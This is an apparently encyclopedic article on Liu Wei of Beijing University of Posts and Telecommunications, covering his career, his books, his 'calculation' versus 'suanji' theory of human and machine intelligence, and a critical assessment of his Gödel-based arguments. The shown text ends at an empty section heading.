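# Liu Wei (刘伟) of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications: career, books and public views on AI

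## Education, posts and laboratory

Liu Wei (刘伟) is a Chinese engineer who studies how people and machines work together. He is on the staff of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT), has directed a laboratory there for human–machine interaction and cognitive engineering, and has written several books on artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim in the debate about AI is that intelligence comes from people, objects and surroundings acting on one another, rather than from the brain or the human being alone. Liu (2022) made this argument in *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence*, an article for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, and added that AI, which works by logic, covers only part of that interaction. He also writes commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and, by his own account, has taken part in several international security forums.

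A different Liu Wei (劉偉), an interaction-design researcher with a doctorate from Delft, has been a professor at the University of Macau since September 2025. The name is very common, and the editors of dblp, a computer science bibliography, number their Wei Lius to tell them apart. Number 53 is affiliated with a different BUPT laboratory, one for computer networking, so a paper signed "Wei Liu, BUPT" may be by someone else.

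### Two terms, one cockpit

Liu's doctorate is in human–machine–environment system engineering, which studies and designs systems of people, machines and working conditions as a whole. For example, an engineer in this field might study whether a tired pilot in turbulence will read an altimeter correctly, which cannot be determined by testing the altimeter on a bench.

His work also draws on situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot may be descending through cloud towards a runway with a ridge in the way. The pilot perceives that the altimeter reads 2,400 feet, that the aircraft is sinking at 1,200 feet a minute, and that the chart marks the ridge at 1,800 feet. The pilot then comprehends that the aircraft is too low for this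 stage of the approach, and projects that, with 600 feet to lose, it will be level with the top of the ridge in thirty seconds. A pilot can fail at any level, for instance by misreading the altimeter, or by reading it correctly but believing the ridge is already behind the aircraft.

Whether the pilot does that sum in time depends on the whole system, including fatigue, training, the altimeter's position on the panel, what the autopilot is doing, and the cloud that hides the ridge. These factors also affect each other. In clear air, a badly placed altimeter may do no harm, because the pilot can see the ridge.

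A chapter of *人机环境系统融合智能* (roughly, "Integrated intelligence of the human–machine–environment system"), a 2025 book from Tsinghua University Press, describes how to design such a system. The designer first works out what the people, machine and environment each do and how they affect one another, then sets the system's goals and gives each part a role in reaching them. The next step is to design the interactions between human and machine, human and environment, and machine and environment, the last of which happen without a person in between. Information has to flow among all the parts, and the designer keeps adjusting the system as demands change. For the approach over the ridge, this might mean a radar altimeter that measures the distance to the ground directly, an alarm that the pilot cannot mistake for any other, and a standing rule that the pilot climbs when the alarm sounds.

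In his 2022 article, Liu gave each of the three parts its own situation awareness: a human one, a "physical" one for the machine and a "geographical" one for the environment. He wrote that the three usually share the same structure, and that what a person notices and does depends on the whole system. Since an environment can't perceive anything, the idea makes most sense as a description of how well the three match. For example, a pilot's mental picture, the instrument readings and the actual terrain normally agree, and the danger comes when they don't.

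Liu also draws the boundary of situation awareness differently from Endsley. In *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on intelligence"), Liu (2026) uses the standard Chinese term, 态势感知, for an accurate grasp of the present, which a system reaches through sensors, data and rules. For forecasting he uses a separate term, 势态知感, made by swapping the two characters in each half of the first. In his military example, a commander learns from radar and satellites where the enemy is (态势感知), then has to guess, from experience and partly by intuition, what the enemy will do (势态知感). Most of Endsley's third level thus falls outside situation awareness as Liu uses the term in this article. The distinction is not strict, since the thirty-second sum in the cockpit is a forecast that a cheap computer can make, and one of Liu's own examples of 势态知感 is weather prediction with climate models.

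### Beihang, Cambridge, BUPT

Liu trained at Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, usually called Beihang. The author note in his book *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2023), published by Elsevier, lists a Beihang PhD in "Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering", the older English name of the field. An undated author note at the digital library Everand also describes him as a doctor of engineering from Beihang. Neither note gives the year of the doctorate or lists a separate first degree. The 2023 note states that he "graduated from" Beihang "and received a PhD", which could mean he took an earlier degree there as well or could refer only to the doctorate.

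The first firm date in Liu's career is October 2013, when he returned from a visit to the University of Cambridge. According to the Everand note, he was a visiting scholar there, which normally means a guest rather than an employee or student. It is not known when the visit began, which department hosted him or what he worked on. In his preface, Liu fondly recalls the statue of Confucius in Clare College's garden, the River Cam and the site of a Roman camp, but this is not evidence that the college hosted him. His author notes mention no other appointment abroad.

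He treats his return from Cambridge as a turning point. He opens the preface by writing that since October 2013 he has grown more and more uneasy about the wave of AI built on machine learning, the technique by which computers pick up patterns from data. He grants that machine learning is useful but worries that it will get in the way of intelligence as people hope to see it. In support, he quotes Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, who would rather speak of "IA", the augmenting of human intelligence, than of AI. *From Cambridge to Beijing*, an earlier book, takes its title from the journey.

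The year in which Liu joined BUPT is another gap. He was there by December 2022, when *Science and Technology Daily* printed his article with a BUPT byline. After that the sources differ on both his rank and his school:

| Source | Rank | School at BUPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (2023) | Professor | AI College |
| Everand author note (undated) | Professor | none given |
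| *关于智能的思考* (2026) | 特聘研究员 (specially appointed researcher) | School of Intelligent Engineering and Automation |

The two ranks may be similar, since 研究员 is the senior grade on the research track in Chinese universities, level with professor on the teaching track. The prefix 特聘 marks a special appointment whose terms each university sets. Liu may have changed posts, or "professor" may have been the easiest English translation of the post he already had. The difference in schools is harder to explain by translation. Either he changed schools between the two publications or BUPT reorganised its departments, and neither the book nor the article contains an explanation.

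The article is the better source for Liu's current position because it is much more recent. The journal, 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), received it on 11 March 2025, and Liu revised it that October. The first chapter of the Elsevier book opens with the events of 2020, which suggests that parts of the text were some years old when the English edition came out. A BUPT staff page would settle the question, but searches found none for him.

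### The laboratory

The evidence that Liu has run a laboratory comes from press bylines. One from 1 December 2022 names him as director of BUPT's "Human-machine Interaction and Cognitive Engineering Laboratory". A later byline, on an opinion piece he wrote for CGTN that the Lao News Agency reprinted, begins the laboratory's name with "Human-Computer Interaction" instead. This is almost certainly the same laboratory, since the Chinese term 人机交互 can be translated either way.

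The Lao copy is undated, but its contents place it in the spring of 2024. In it, Liu calls AI-generated content one of the hottest topics at that year's Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024) dates the forum's panel on that subject to 27 March 2024. CGTN therefore still described Liu as director that spring, and no later source gives him the title. The 2026 article does not mention the laboratory, but this is weak evidence that he was no longer director, because the 2023 author note also omits it and the press was calling him its director at the time.

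No available source gives the laboratory's founding date, size or staff list. Cognitive engineering, the second half of its name, is the design of tools and tasks around the way people perceive, remember and decide. A typical product is a cockpit alarm that a frightened pilot will still understand. The best clue to the laboratory's work is the list of research fields that Liu attaches to his publications. In the 2026 article, the list includes human–machine hybrid intelligence (his name for what people and machines achieve by working together), human–machine interaction, user experience, analytic philosophy, and methods for analysing and predicting behaviour. The 2023 list overlaps heavily but has one item missing from the later list, the military application of intelligent systems. This difference is weak evidence of a change of direction, because the 2023 list ends in "etc." and authors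 trim such lists to suit the publication.

In the 2026 article, Liu cites a 2024 book he wrote with Tan Wenhui (谭文辉) and Liu Xin (刘欣), and a journal article from the same year that he wrote with Zou Yangyang (邹阳洋) and Sun Weiyi (孙维一). The references don't list affiliations, so these four co-authors may or may not have belonged to the laboratory.

### Outside roles

Liu's author notes also list several positions outside BUPT, without start dates. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, and no page found from the organizations concerned confirms the roles, so they are reported here on his word.

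Two of Liu's posts concern security. According to the Everand note, he is an expert in the AI group of a centre for strategy and security at Tsinghua University, and vice-chairman of the cognition branch of a national association for command and control. Command and control means gathering information about one's own forces and the enemy's and turning it into orders. Situation awareness matters there as much as in a cockpit, so Liu's training makes him a natural choice for the branch.

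According to the Everand note, Liu also sits on the national technical committee for ergonomics standards, assesses proposals for the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major public funder of research, and advises a development centre for information and electronic engineering. The note also lists him as a senior member of the Chinese artificial intelligence society, which is a membership grade, not an office. It lists more than 70 papers, four monographs and two translations by him, but the count is hard to use without knowing when he made it.

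In his 2023 book, Liu lists three forums he attended: a "China-USA AI Dialogue", the Beijing Xiangshan Forum and the ninth World Peace Forum. The Xiangshan Forum is China's main international defence conference. The World Peace Forum is a security conference hosted by Tsinghua University, and its ninth meeting took place in July 2021. The Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after the book had appeared, so by the "Dialogue" Liu presumably means one of the earlier unofficial exchanges between scholars and former officials. He doesn't say what he did at any of the three, and may have been a speaker or simply a guest.

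## Books and essays, 2019 to 2026

Liu published four books about intelligence between 2019 and 2024, and a fifth, from 2025, is very probably his as well.

| Year | Title | Subtitle | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 追问人工智能 (Questioning AI) | From Cambridge to Beijing | Science Press |
| 2021 | 人机融合 (Human–machine fusion) | Beyond artificial intelligence | Tsinghua University Press |
| 2023 | *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* | Beyond Artificial Intelligence | Elsevier |
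| 2024 | 人机环境系统智能 (Human–machine–environment system intelligence), with Tan Wenhui and Liu Xin | Beyond human–machine fusion | Science Press |
| 2025 | 人机环境系统融合智能 (Integrated intelligence of the human–machine–environment system) | The possibility of surpassing human intelligence | Tsinghua University Press |

Going by the titles, Liu began by questioning AI, then in 2021 proposed going beyond it by joining people to machines, and by 2024 wanted to go further by including the environment. His ideas probably changed less than his titles did. His doctorate already dealt with people, machines and the environment together, and in the preface to the 2023 book he describes AI as a product of all three interacting.

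No publisher's description or table of contents has turned up for the 2019, 2021 or 2024 book. Liu later called the 2019 book "a visible journey", which suggests that it is at least partly about his travels. The other clues come from his 2026 essay, which cites all three books. Liu cites the 2019 book when he describes an expert who makes a diagnosis partly from the manual and partly from experience. He cites the 2021 book when he says that scheming in politics, war and business does not always follow logic, and the 2024 book when he says that chess players start by memorising games and end up with a feel for the board. These citations would suit books about what people can do without rules, but the essay's references don't always fit the text. For example, Liu cites a review of cognitive architectures (software designs for imitating the mind) for the story of a child raised by wolves.

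Liu is very probably the author of the 2025 book, or one of several. Tsinghua University Press has put part of a chapter online, and the sample names no author, but its wording is strong evidence that he wrote it. The chapter ties calculation to facts and suanji (purposeful reckoning) to values, as Liu does, and splits the Chinese term for situation awareness into its four characters, as he also habitually does. Liu left the book out of the 2026 essay's references, although six of the eleven items there are his own works. This is only weak evidence against his authorship, because he submitted the essay in March 2025 and the sample has a typesetting stamp of 22 April 2025. He could have added the book when he revised the essay that October, but authors often don't.

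The chapter describes four stages in the development of human–machine hybrid intelligence. At first, people and computers do separate jobs and communicate through a simple interface. Then they share a job, as when a factory machine does the repetitive work and a person does whatever needs flexibility. In the third stage they begin to fuse, for instance through a neural interface that connects a brain to a computer. Finally they merge completely into a new kind of agent that learns and evolves by itself, which presumably explains the subtitle. The chapter is vague about how to reach this last stage. The obstacles it lists (data-hungry algorithms, imperfect sensors, privacy, interface design, and law and ethics) would apply equally to existing products such as smart speakers. Its history is also imprecise, since it counts Soar, a 1980s program from Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest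 attempts at hybrid intelligence, but Soar modelled human problem-solving and needed no human partner.

### The Elsevier book

Elsevier published *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* on 7 January 2023. It is most likely an English version of the 2021 book, although its title and copyright pages name neither an original nor a translator. Tsinghua University Press, which published the 2021 book, holds the copyright, and the subtitle is the same. The preface is better evidence, because in it Liu calls *From Cambridge to Beijing* his "last book". That was true in 2021 but not in 2023, when the 2021 book was more recent. The opening on the events of 2020 would also suit a book published in 2021.

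The English version may not be complete. Elsevier's website lists two sections that are missing from the printed table of contents, "The Secret of The Algorithm" and "The Enemy of Situation Awareness", which seem to have been cut or merged before printing. Liu's 2026 essay lists the 2021 and 2023 books separately, but authors often list translations that way. Comparing the two books' tables of contents would probably show whether the English version is complete.

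Liu writes in the preface that the book "starts with skepticism". After he came back from Cambridge, his unease about machine learning led him to ask how far today's AI is from the intelligence people expect, and whether AI began the way experts describe. He wrote down what he saw, heard and read on the subject, in China and abroad, and the notes grew into the book.

The book was made from notes and ranges widely. Chapter 1 starts with the pandemic. Liu points out that in 2020 the United States had the world's best conditions for AI and also its highest numbers of COVID-19 infections and deaths. He reads this as an imbalance between people, machines and environment, and concludes that China and the United States are competing in how well they integrate the three as well as in AI itself. This is thin evidence, because a country's death toll also depends on its population, its policies and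 how it counts deaths.

He then returns to the philosophers, quoting Mencius, for whom wisdom was the sense of right and wrong, and turning to David Hume, who asked whether values can be derived from facts. Liu thinks Hume's question may be the way into strong AI (AI with the full range of human intelligence), and complains that many people in the field have never heard of Hume. In later chapters he introduces hybrid intelligence, denies that intelligence is essentially data, algorithms, computing power or knowledge, and sets out three obstacles he thinks AI cannot overcome. The book ends with four pages containing a hundred questions about intelligence.

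Elsevier describes the book as focused on deep situation awareness, Liu's extension of situation awareness to meaning, intention and value. The chapter on it is the shortest of the eleven, at 12 pages, but Liu returns to the subject in the military chapters and in chapter 10.

### War and the human commander

Two chapters, totalling 42 pages, are about war. The first, "Military intelligence", is about armed forces' use of AI and human–machine systems, not spying. Liu covers the concept and its history, the American armed forces, and what he thinks will decide future wars. The second is about what he calls "antiartificial intelligence", meaning ways to counter an opponent's AI. It also has a section on the American military, and one on how the subject relates to human–machine hybrids. A 30-page chapter covers autonomy, a system's capacity to act without a person directing each step, which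 matters to civilian engineers too. Liu discusses its history, theory and models, and then where future investment should go.

The interest in the United States fits the opening pages, where Liu describes the two countries as wrestling over AI. It also fits Elsevier's description of the book as theoretical support for a national strategy on intelligence.

Liu wants to keep people in command. In the three-page conference paper *How do we move towards true artificial intelligence*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) wrote that future military command systems must have both human and machine staff. They think people are better at grasping a whole situation and judging what matters, while machines are better at working out details precisely. They also expect people to catch a machine's mistakes by imagining how things could be otherwise. For instance, a machine might work flawlessly from a report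 the enemy had planted, and a suspicious officer might ask what would follow if the report were false.

In the 2026 essay, Liu gives commanders the similar role of judging what the sensors can't show. He writes that relying on data and rules alone fails when a situation is complex and uncertain, but that relying on intuition and experience alone easily leads to misjudgement.

This leaves open who should prevail when the commander and the machine disagree. The 2021 paper has a rule for dividing the work, but the English is garbled. One clause reads "when the calculation is greater than the calculation", probably because the translator used the same word for calculation and *suanji*. If so, the rule is that the machine should lead where calculation matters more, the person should lead where *suanji* matters more, and person and machine should work together where the two matter equally. To apply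 it, a commander would have to know which matters more in a given case, and the paper doesn't explain how to tell. In the 2023 book, Liu avoids the translation problem by leaving *suanji* in Chinese.

### Three journal essays

Alongside his later books, Liu wrote three essays for *Science & Technology Review*. The earliest, 人机智能的分界 ("The boundary between human and machine intelligence"), appeared in 2023 and is eleven pages long. Judging by its title, it is about what people and machines each do, like his 2021 and 2023 books.

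The second essay is much broader. In *Intelligence that spans disciplines, fields, cultures, and civilizations*, Liu, Zou and Sun (2024) rely largely on dividing intelligence into pairs: advanced and ordinary, technological and artistic, mathematical and non-mathematical, changing and unchanging. Some of the pairs are hard to use. For example, Liu and his co-authors count deep learning as advanced intelligence and basic pattern recognition as ordinary, yet recognising patterns is much of what deep learning does. The essay appeared on 13 December 2024 in a group of articles on "cross-domain" AI technology.

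The paper lists BUPT's School of Artificial Intelligence as the affiliation of Liu and his co-authors, Zou Yangyang and Sun Weiyi, so Zou and Sun were colleagues or students there. Its author note gives Liu's title as 研究员, so he had a research-track title while he was still at that school. This makes it more likely that "professor" in the 2023 book was just a convenient translation.

By 2026 Liu had narrowed the pairs to one, calculation and suanji, and based a definition of intelligence on it. The journal published *Thoughts on intelligence* as commentary on 13 March 2026.

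### Experiments and reception

Much of this work can fairly be called commentary. The 2021 paper and the 2026 essay define terms, draw distinctions and give examples but report no experiments, and the abstract of the 2024 essay mentions none. The funding is consistent with this description. Two programmes for philosophy and the social sciences funded the 2024 essay, and the 2021 paper came out of an education ministry project on teaching AI ethics to college students.

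The 2021 paper comes closest to mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest treating values as vectors, quantities that have a direction as well as a size. A commander who wants to arrive quickly and avoid casualties has two conflicting aims, and adding their vectors might give a compromise. This would only work if the model defined what the directions stand for and how to measure the lengths, which Liu and colleagues don't do. They also admit that such a model has too many directions to be usable. The sourcing is poor too, since they cite a review of social media in health care for their claim about which parts of situation awareness concern facts and which concern values.

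They were also wrong to write in 2021 that the gains from statistical algorithms were exhausted. By 2023 the statistical approach had produced GPT-4.

Liu's group could test his ideas with a method developed by Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness he builds on. Researchers stop a flight simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask the pilot what is happening and what will happen next. The group could compare how many correct answers pilots give when working alone and when working with a machine designed on Liu's principles. No such experiment by the group has turned up, nor has any other with a design and numerical results. The most likely place to find one is a nine-page article of 2023 in the *Journal of Command and Control*, in which Wang Yuhu and Liu Wei present a model of how a human–machine team understands a situation. This Liu Wei is almost certainly the one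 at BUPT, because a Yuhu Wang from BUPT also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites both that article and the 2024 book. It surveys how people and machines can make decisions together in war, medicine and driving. None of its ten authors is among Liu's known co-authors, so the citations are independent. The 2024 book is the second of 149 references, and since the list seems to follow the order of the text, the review probably cites it in the introduction.

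Li and colleagues propose a scheme that resembles Liu's. People would lead when a task is open-ended and highly uncertain, machines would lead when uncertainty is lower, and the two would work as equals when their strengths complement each other. Two citations are too little evidence to credit Liu with this scheme. The review also cites J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 article on "man-computer symbiosis", which proposed a similar partnership, and a speech by the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on human–machine–environment system engineering, from the proceedings of a 1993 conference. Li and colleagues know Liu's book but conclude that the field is still in its infancy and has no unified, mature theory.

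No published review of any of the five books has turned up in Chinese or English, nor has a reliable count of how often other researchers cite them.

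## His theory of human and machine intelligence

Liu divides intelligence into a rule-following part, at which machines excel, and a freer part, which he attributes mainly to people. He sets out the theory most fully in his 2026 essay *Thoughts on intelligence*, where he calls intelligence an adaptive capability and gives a person's decision, a running program and a city's smart traffic network as examples. The preface to his 2023 book makes many of the same points and adds several distinctions.

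### Calculation, suanji and jisuanji

The theory's main terms are a play on words. The ordinary Chinese word for calculation is 计算 (*jisuan*). Swapping its two characters gives 算计 (*suanji*), which in everyday speech means scheming. Liu uses "calculation" for work that follows explicit rules from given information to a definite answer, such as solving an equation. He uses "suanji" for purposeful reckoning when information is missing and no rule settles the matter. It draws on intuition, analogy and experience. It also keeps some of its everyday meaning, since it includes guessing how others will react and hiding one's own intentions. For example, a shopkeeper is calculating when she adds up the day's takings, and using suanji when she lets a rival overhear that business is terrible.

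The first two characters of jisuanji (计算计) are the word for calculation, and the last two are suanji. The term also sounds almost exactly like 计算机, the Chinese word for "computer". In the 2023 preface, Liu describes jisuanji as the machine's calculation plus the human's, and suggests that designers could use this combination to correct errors. Later in the book he calls the Eight Trigrams, the figures that Chinese diviners read, a typical jisuanji system. Presumably he means that a diviner constructs a figure by fixed rules and then interprets it for the occasion.

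English readers can easily misunderstand the theory. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues is garbled, and the English abstract of the 2026 essay uses "computationality" for calculation and "calculative rationality" for suanji, so a reader may well think the second phrase means calculation.

### Facts, values and abilities

Liu ties calculation to facts and suanji to values. For example, whether a bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry is a question of fact, and whether the town should spend its money on the bridge or a school is a question of value. He gives conflicting answers to Hume's question of whether values can be derived from facts. In one chapter of the 2023 book he suggests that joining people and machines may be a "secret channel" to solving it. In a later chapter he writes that nobody can ever truly solve it, because values vary from person to person. The 2025 Tsinghua book, very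 probably his, is more moderate. It treats facts and values as separate categories, but adds that a moral rule such as the ban on killing may rest partly on the fact that people need a peaceful society to live in.

In the preface, Liu also distinguishes function from ability. A function is the usefulness of a lifeless thing, such as a hammer, car or robot. An ability is what a living thing shows in carrying out a task, and he counts even the reproduction of plants. By these definitions a robot can't have an ability whatever it does, so the distinction is useless as evidence about the limits of AI.

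A third distinction, also from the preface, sorts systems by how much of their working is settled in advance:

| | Input | Processing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | fixed | programmable | fixed |
| AI | partly fixed | programmable | partly fixed |
| Intelligence | uncertain | not programmable | uncertain |

A bottling line fits the top row well. A chatbot is harder to place, since people can type anything into it and its makers can't predict what will come out. Its input and output match the row for intelligence, and only the middle column keeps it in the row for AI. In that column, though, Liu assumes what he needs to prove, that no program could do what intelligence does. Uncertain output is also a poor mark of intelligence, since a good doctor who sees the same X-ray twice should give the same diagnosis.

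### Deep situation awareness

Liu's idea of deep situation awareness extends Endsley's three levels (perceiving, comprehending, projecting) to a joint system of people and machines. He wants such a system to recognise implied meanings as well as literal ones. For example, an air traffic controller may hear a pilot say "we're all right for now" and realise from the tone that the aircraft is in trouble. The system should also track how the whole situation is developing and correct itself as it goes.

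In his account of self-correction, Liu distinguishes machine feedback from what he calls reflection. A thermostat switches on the heating when a room is cold, whereas a person can notice the cold and decide to put up with it until evening to save money. Liu writes that intention can be delayed, strengthened or weakened in this way, and that feedback only approximates the simplest purposeful behaviour.

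He also describes a "leapfrog" effect of long training, in which an experienced operator goes straight from perceiving to acting without the analysis in between. He compares this to someone walking, chewing gum, chatting and opening an umbrella at once. This is a fair description of skill, but he adds that the system then works almost by perfect automatic control, which seems inconsistent with a scheme that puts automation furthest from intelligence.

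In the book, Liu sketches a way to model all this. He splits the Chinese term for situation awareness, 态势感知, into its four characters, and proposes to represent the present state (态) by salience, the trend (势) by value, sensing (感) by response time and understanding (知) by accuracy. A recurrent neural network, a program that carries information forward from earlier steps in a sequence, would then process them. He leaves open how to quantify value, the hardest of the four. The proposal weakens his larger claim, because a neural network that handled trends and values would be doing by calculation what he reserves for suanji.

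In the 2026 essay, Liu assigns 态势感知, the grasp of the present, to calculation, and his reversed term 势态知感, the anticipation of trends, to suanji. In the 2023 book he had followed Endsley in treating prediction as part of situation awareness, as other Chinese researchers still do. For instance, the abstract of the paper *Dark Situation Evaluating* defines 态势感知 as perceiving, understanding and predicting the elements of an environment. The reversed term is therefore mostly a new name for Endsley's prediction level. Liu's real additions to Endsley's model are attention to hidden meaning and to values.

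### A concert lets out

One of the essay's examples is a smart traffic system. It gathers data on roads, vehicles and signals to establish how traffic is moving now (态势感知). It then has to adjust its controls for expected traffic, changes in the weather and special events (势态知感). Liu doesn't say which of these steps a person performs, but elsewhere in the essay he assigns data processing to the machine and value judgements to the human.

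Suppose a concert ends at ten o'clock and 1,500 cars head for the same road. The road can carry 1,200 cars an hour and 600 an hour are already using it, so it has room for 600 more an hour and the queue will take two and a half hours to clear. Opening the bus lane to cars would make room for another 400 an hour and cut that time to an hour and a half, but it would also delay the buses that take night staff to the hospital.

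On Liu's principles the machine counts the cars, and a person decides whether saving drivers up to an hour is worth making nurses late. This is a sensible division of labour. The problem is the forecast that comes between the two steps, which the essay classes as suanji because it concerns the future. Like the pilot's sum in the cockpit, the forecast is simple arithmetic, and the length of the queue at half past eleven is a fact, even if nobody can observe it until then. Liu treats the distinction between present and future as if it were the distinction between facts and values. His medical example has the same problem. In it, a system predicts the course of a patient's illness from live data and offers the doctor a choice of treatments. The prediction is the machine's work, and the doctor and patient have to decide which risks are worth taking.

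### The argument for joining people and machines

Liu doesn't number his steps, but the essay's main argument comes to this:

1. Intelligence includes more than anyone can formalise, that is, reduce to exact rules.
2. Gödel's incompleteness theorem and people's ease with the liar paradox show as much.
3. Present AI covers only the part that can be formalised.
4. The best system therefore joins people and machines.

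Liu supports the opening claim with examples of great discoveries. Newton calculated from data on the motions of the planets, but he also had a sudden intuition about a falling apple. Einstein needed both tensor equations and the daydream of chasing a beam of light. The intuition and the daydream are good examples of thinking that neither man could have written down as a set of steps.

But "formalise" can mean either that a person can state the rules or that a program can do the job. Go masters can't state all the rules by which they judge a position, yet AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to make such judgements. Liu's examples show that people do many things by rules they can't state. Intuition alone isn't enough to show that machines can't do those things. For that, he would need examples of thinking that no program could carry out.

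### Gödel and the liar

The appeal to Gödel looks like a way to close this gap, since his 1931 theorem applies to every consistent formal system (a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof) that includes enough arithmetic. The theorem shows that any such system leaves some true statement unprovable. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, which amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

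In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this to argue that the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two later books. Lucas reasoned that a machine that proves theorems is equivalent to a formal system, so there is a G that it can't prove. A person can see that G is true, so the person is not that machine. Liu names neither man in the essay and draws a looser lesson, that intelligence is an open system rather than a closed and complete logical one, and can cope with contradictions because it includes suanji. If he means that people can do what no formal system can, he needs something like Lucas's argument, which most logicians who have examined it reject.

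The usual objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. G is true only if the system is consistent, so a person who wants to assert G must first know that it is. Raatikainen (2020) points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that the system can itself prove that G is equivalent to its own consistency. The machine can therefore prove that G is true if the machine is consistent, and so far the person has no advantage.

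The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's answer to this, along with other objections to his argument. Lucas argued that people can step outside a system and find it consistent on other grounds, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. That works for simple, familiar systems, but Lucas's claim covers all systems. Raatikainen shows that someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could also settle every claim of the form "every even number above two is the sum of two primes". There is no reason to think that anyone has such a power. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write down its G. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every formal system or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can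 ever solve.

Liu's version has another weakness. He moves from Gödel's theorem to people's skill with contradictions, but the theorem is about consistent systems, which contain none. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including G, so it is complete.

The liar paradox is the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Liu observes that people don't keep re-evaluating it endlessly but see from the context what is odd about it. A program would evaluate it endlessly only if someone had told it to continue until the answer settled. A computer can also apply the rules of a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

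In his survey of mathematics, Liu expects the field to move closer to suanji, and mentions non-classical logics and fuzzy sets, which allow a statement such as "it's rather hot today" to be partly true. But fuzzy sets have exact rules, and engineers have long used them in software. If they capture some of suanji, then some of suanji can be formalised after all. The 2025 book contains a similar concession, that suanji can in some situations be regarded as calculation.

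### What machines already do

In the essay, Liu regrets that AI has so far dealt only with calculation and has ignored suanji, or perhaps been unable to study it. This is a milder form of the "uncrossable boundary" between human and artificial intelligence that he asserted in his 2022 newspaper article. But about a page later, he writes that when a deep-learning model is given an unfamiliar task, it shows suanji by reasoning flexibly. Both statements could be true if he means that researchers set out to study calculation and got some suanji as a by-product. In that case, suanji isn't unique to humans, and Liu can't use it to show what people add.

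He also describes calculation too narrowly to cover current AI. In the 2023 preface he writes that calculation deals with roughly linear relationships between variables. Deep-learning models, however, rely on non-linear ones. Elsewhere in that book he suggests suanji may be an "irregular" deduction that mixes several kinds of logic. Mixing logics is difficult, but that doesn't mean a program couldn't do it.

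Liu's conclusion that people and machines should work together doesn't follow from the rest of his argument. Even if people have something that machines lack, a person may overrule a machine that was right. Liu himself warns in the 2023 book that people who don't know what they are doing are a serious hidden danger in a human-machine system. Whether a given pairing helps has to be tested. *Dark Situation Evaluating* reports that combining human judgement with machine calculation through augmented reality led to better decisions than traditional situation awareness did. That result supports Liu's conclusion for one kind of task, without depending on Gödel or on any claim about what machines can never do.

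### A test from mathematics

Liu lists creativity as one of the three core features of suanji, and he is sceptical that machines have it. In the 2023 preface he explains AI poetry as words picked from existing poems and recombined by rules. An example from mathematics, seven months after the essay appeared, is harder to explain this way.

In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI had released the day before. They included an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no known fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximate answer than a standard method does. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She told him that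 the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz called this one "alien craziness" and noted that it was neither of the two familiar kinds, the long code and the short code.

"Recombined by rules" poorly describes a construction that surprised a specialist in the problem, even though the proof surely draws on earlier mathematics, as human proofs do. If inventing the construction was suanji, then AI is capable of suanji. Otherwise it was calculation, and creativity no longer distinguishes suanji from calculation.

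Liu does not appear to have commented on the proof, but a reply can be reconstructed from his writings. He complained that AlphaGo pursues a goal set by others, under rules set by others, and has no answer where goals and rules are missing. The Unique Games Conjecture came with both. Subhash Khot formulated it in 2001 as a graduate student at Princeton, according to Communications of the ACM's *Out of Bounds*, and the rules of proof are strict enough for a computer to check. People also decided that the problem mattered. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, which involved some suanji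 in the everyday sense.

This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that machines can't choose goals. Hume's gap between facts and values doesn't help, because people can't derive their values from facts alone either. Liu would have a stronger argument if he said that people *should* choose the goals, since they have to live with the results. He could draw on his 2023 book for this, where he often lists responsibility next to facts and values. But he would still lose his best examples, because Newton's apple and Einstein's beam of light led to ideas about how the world works, which are matters of fact.

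## Public commentary on artificial intelligence

Searches for Liu's writing for the general public found three pieces: a 2016 essay in the journal 学术前沿 ("Academic Frontiers"), the 2022 article in *Science and Technology Daily* and the 2024 commentary for CGTN. There are probably others, since CGTN introduces him as a "special commentator on current affairs". The searches found no press articles, broadcasts or interviews from 2025 or 2026, so his 2026 journal essay is the best guide to his current views, although he doesn't mention large language models (the programs behind chatbots), AI agents or artificial general intelligence in it.

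Liu may also publish on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. An account there called 人机与认知实验室 ("Human–machine and cognition laboratory") could plausibly be his, since its name resembles that of his laboratory, but no source found links it to him or gives its start date or contents. If it is his, it would be the first place to look for his comments on recent AI.

### Hopes for strong AI

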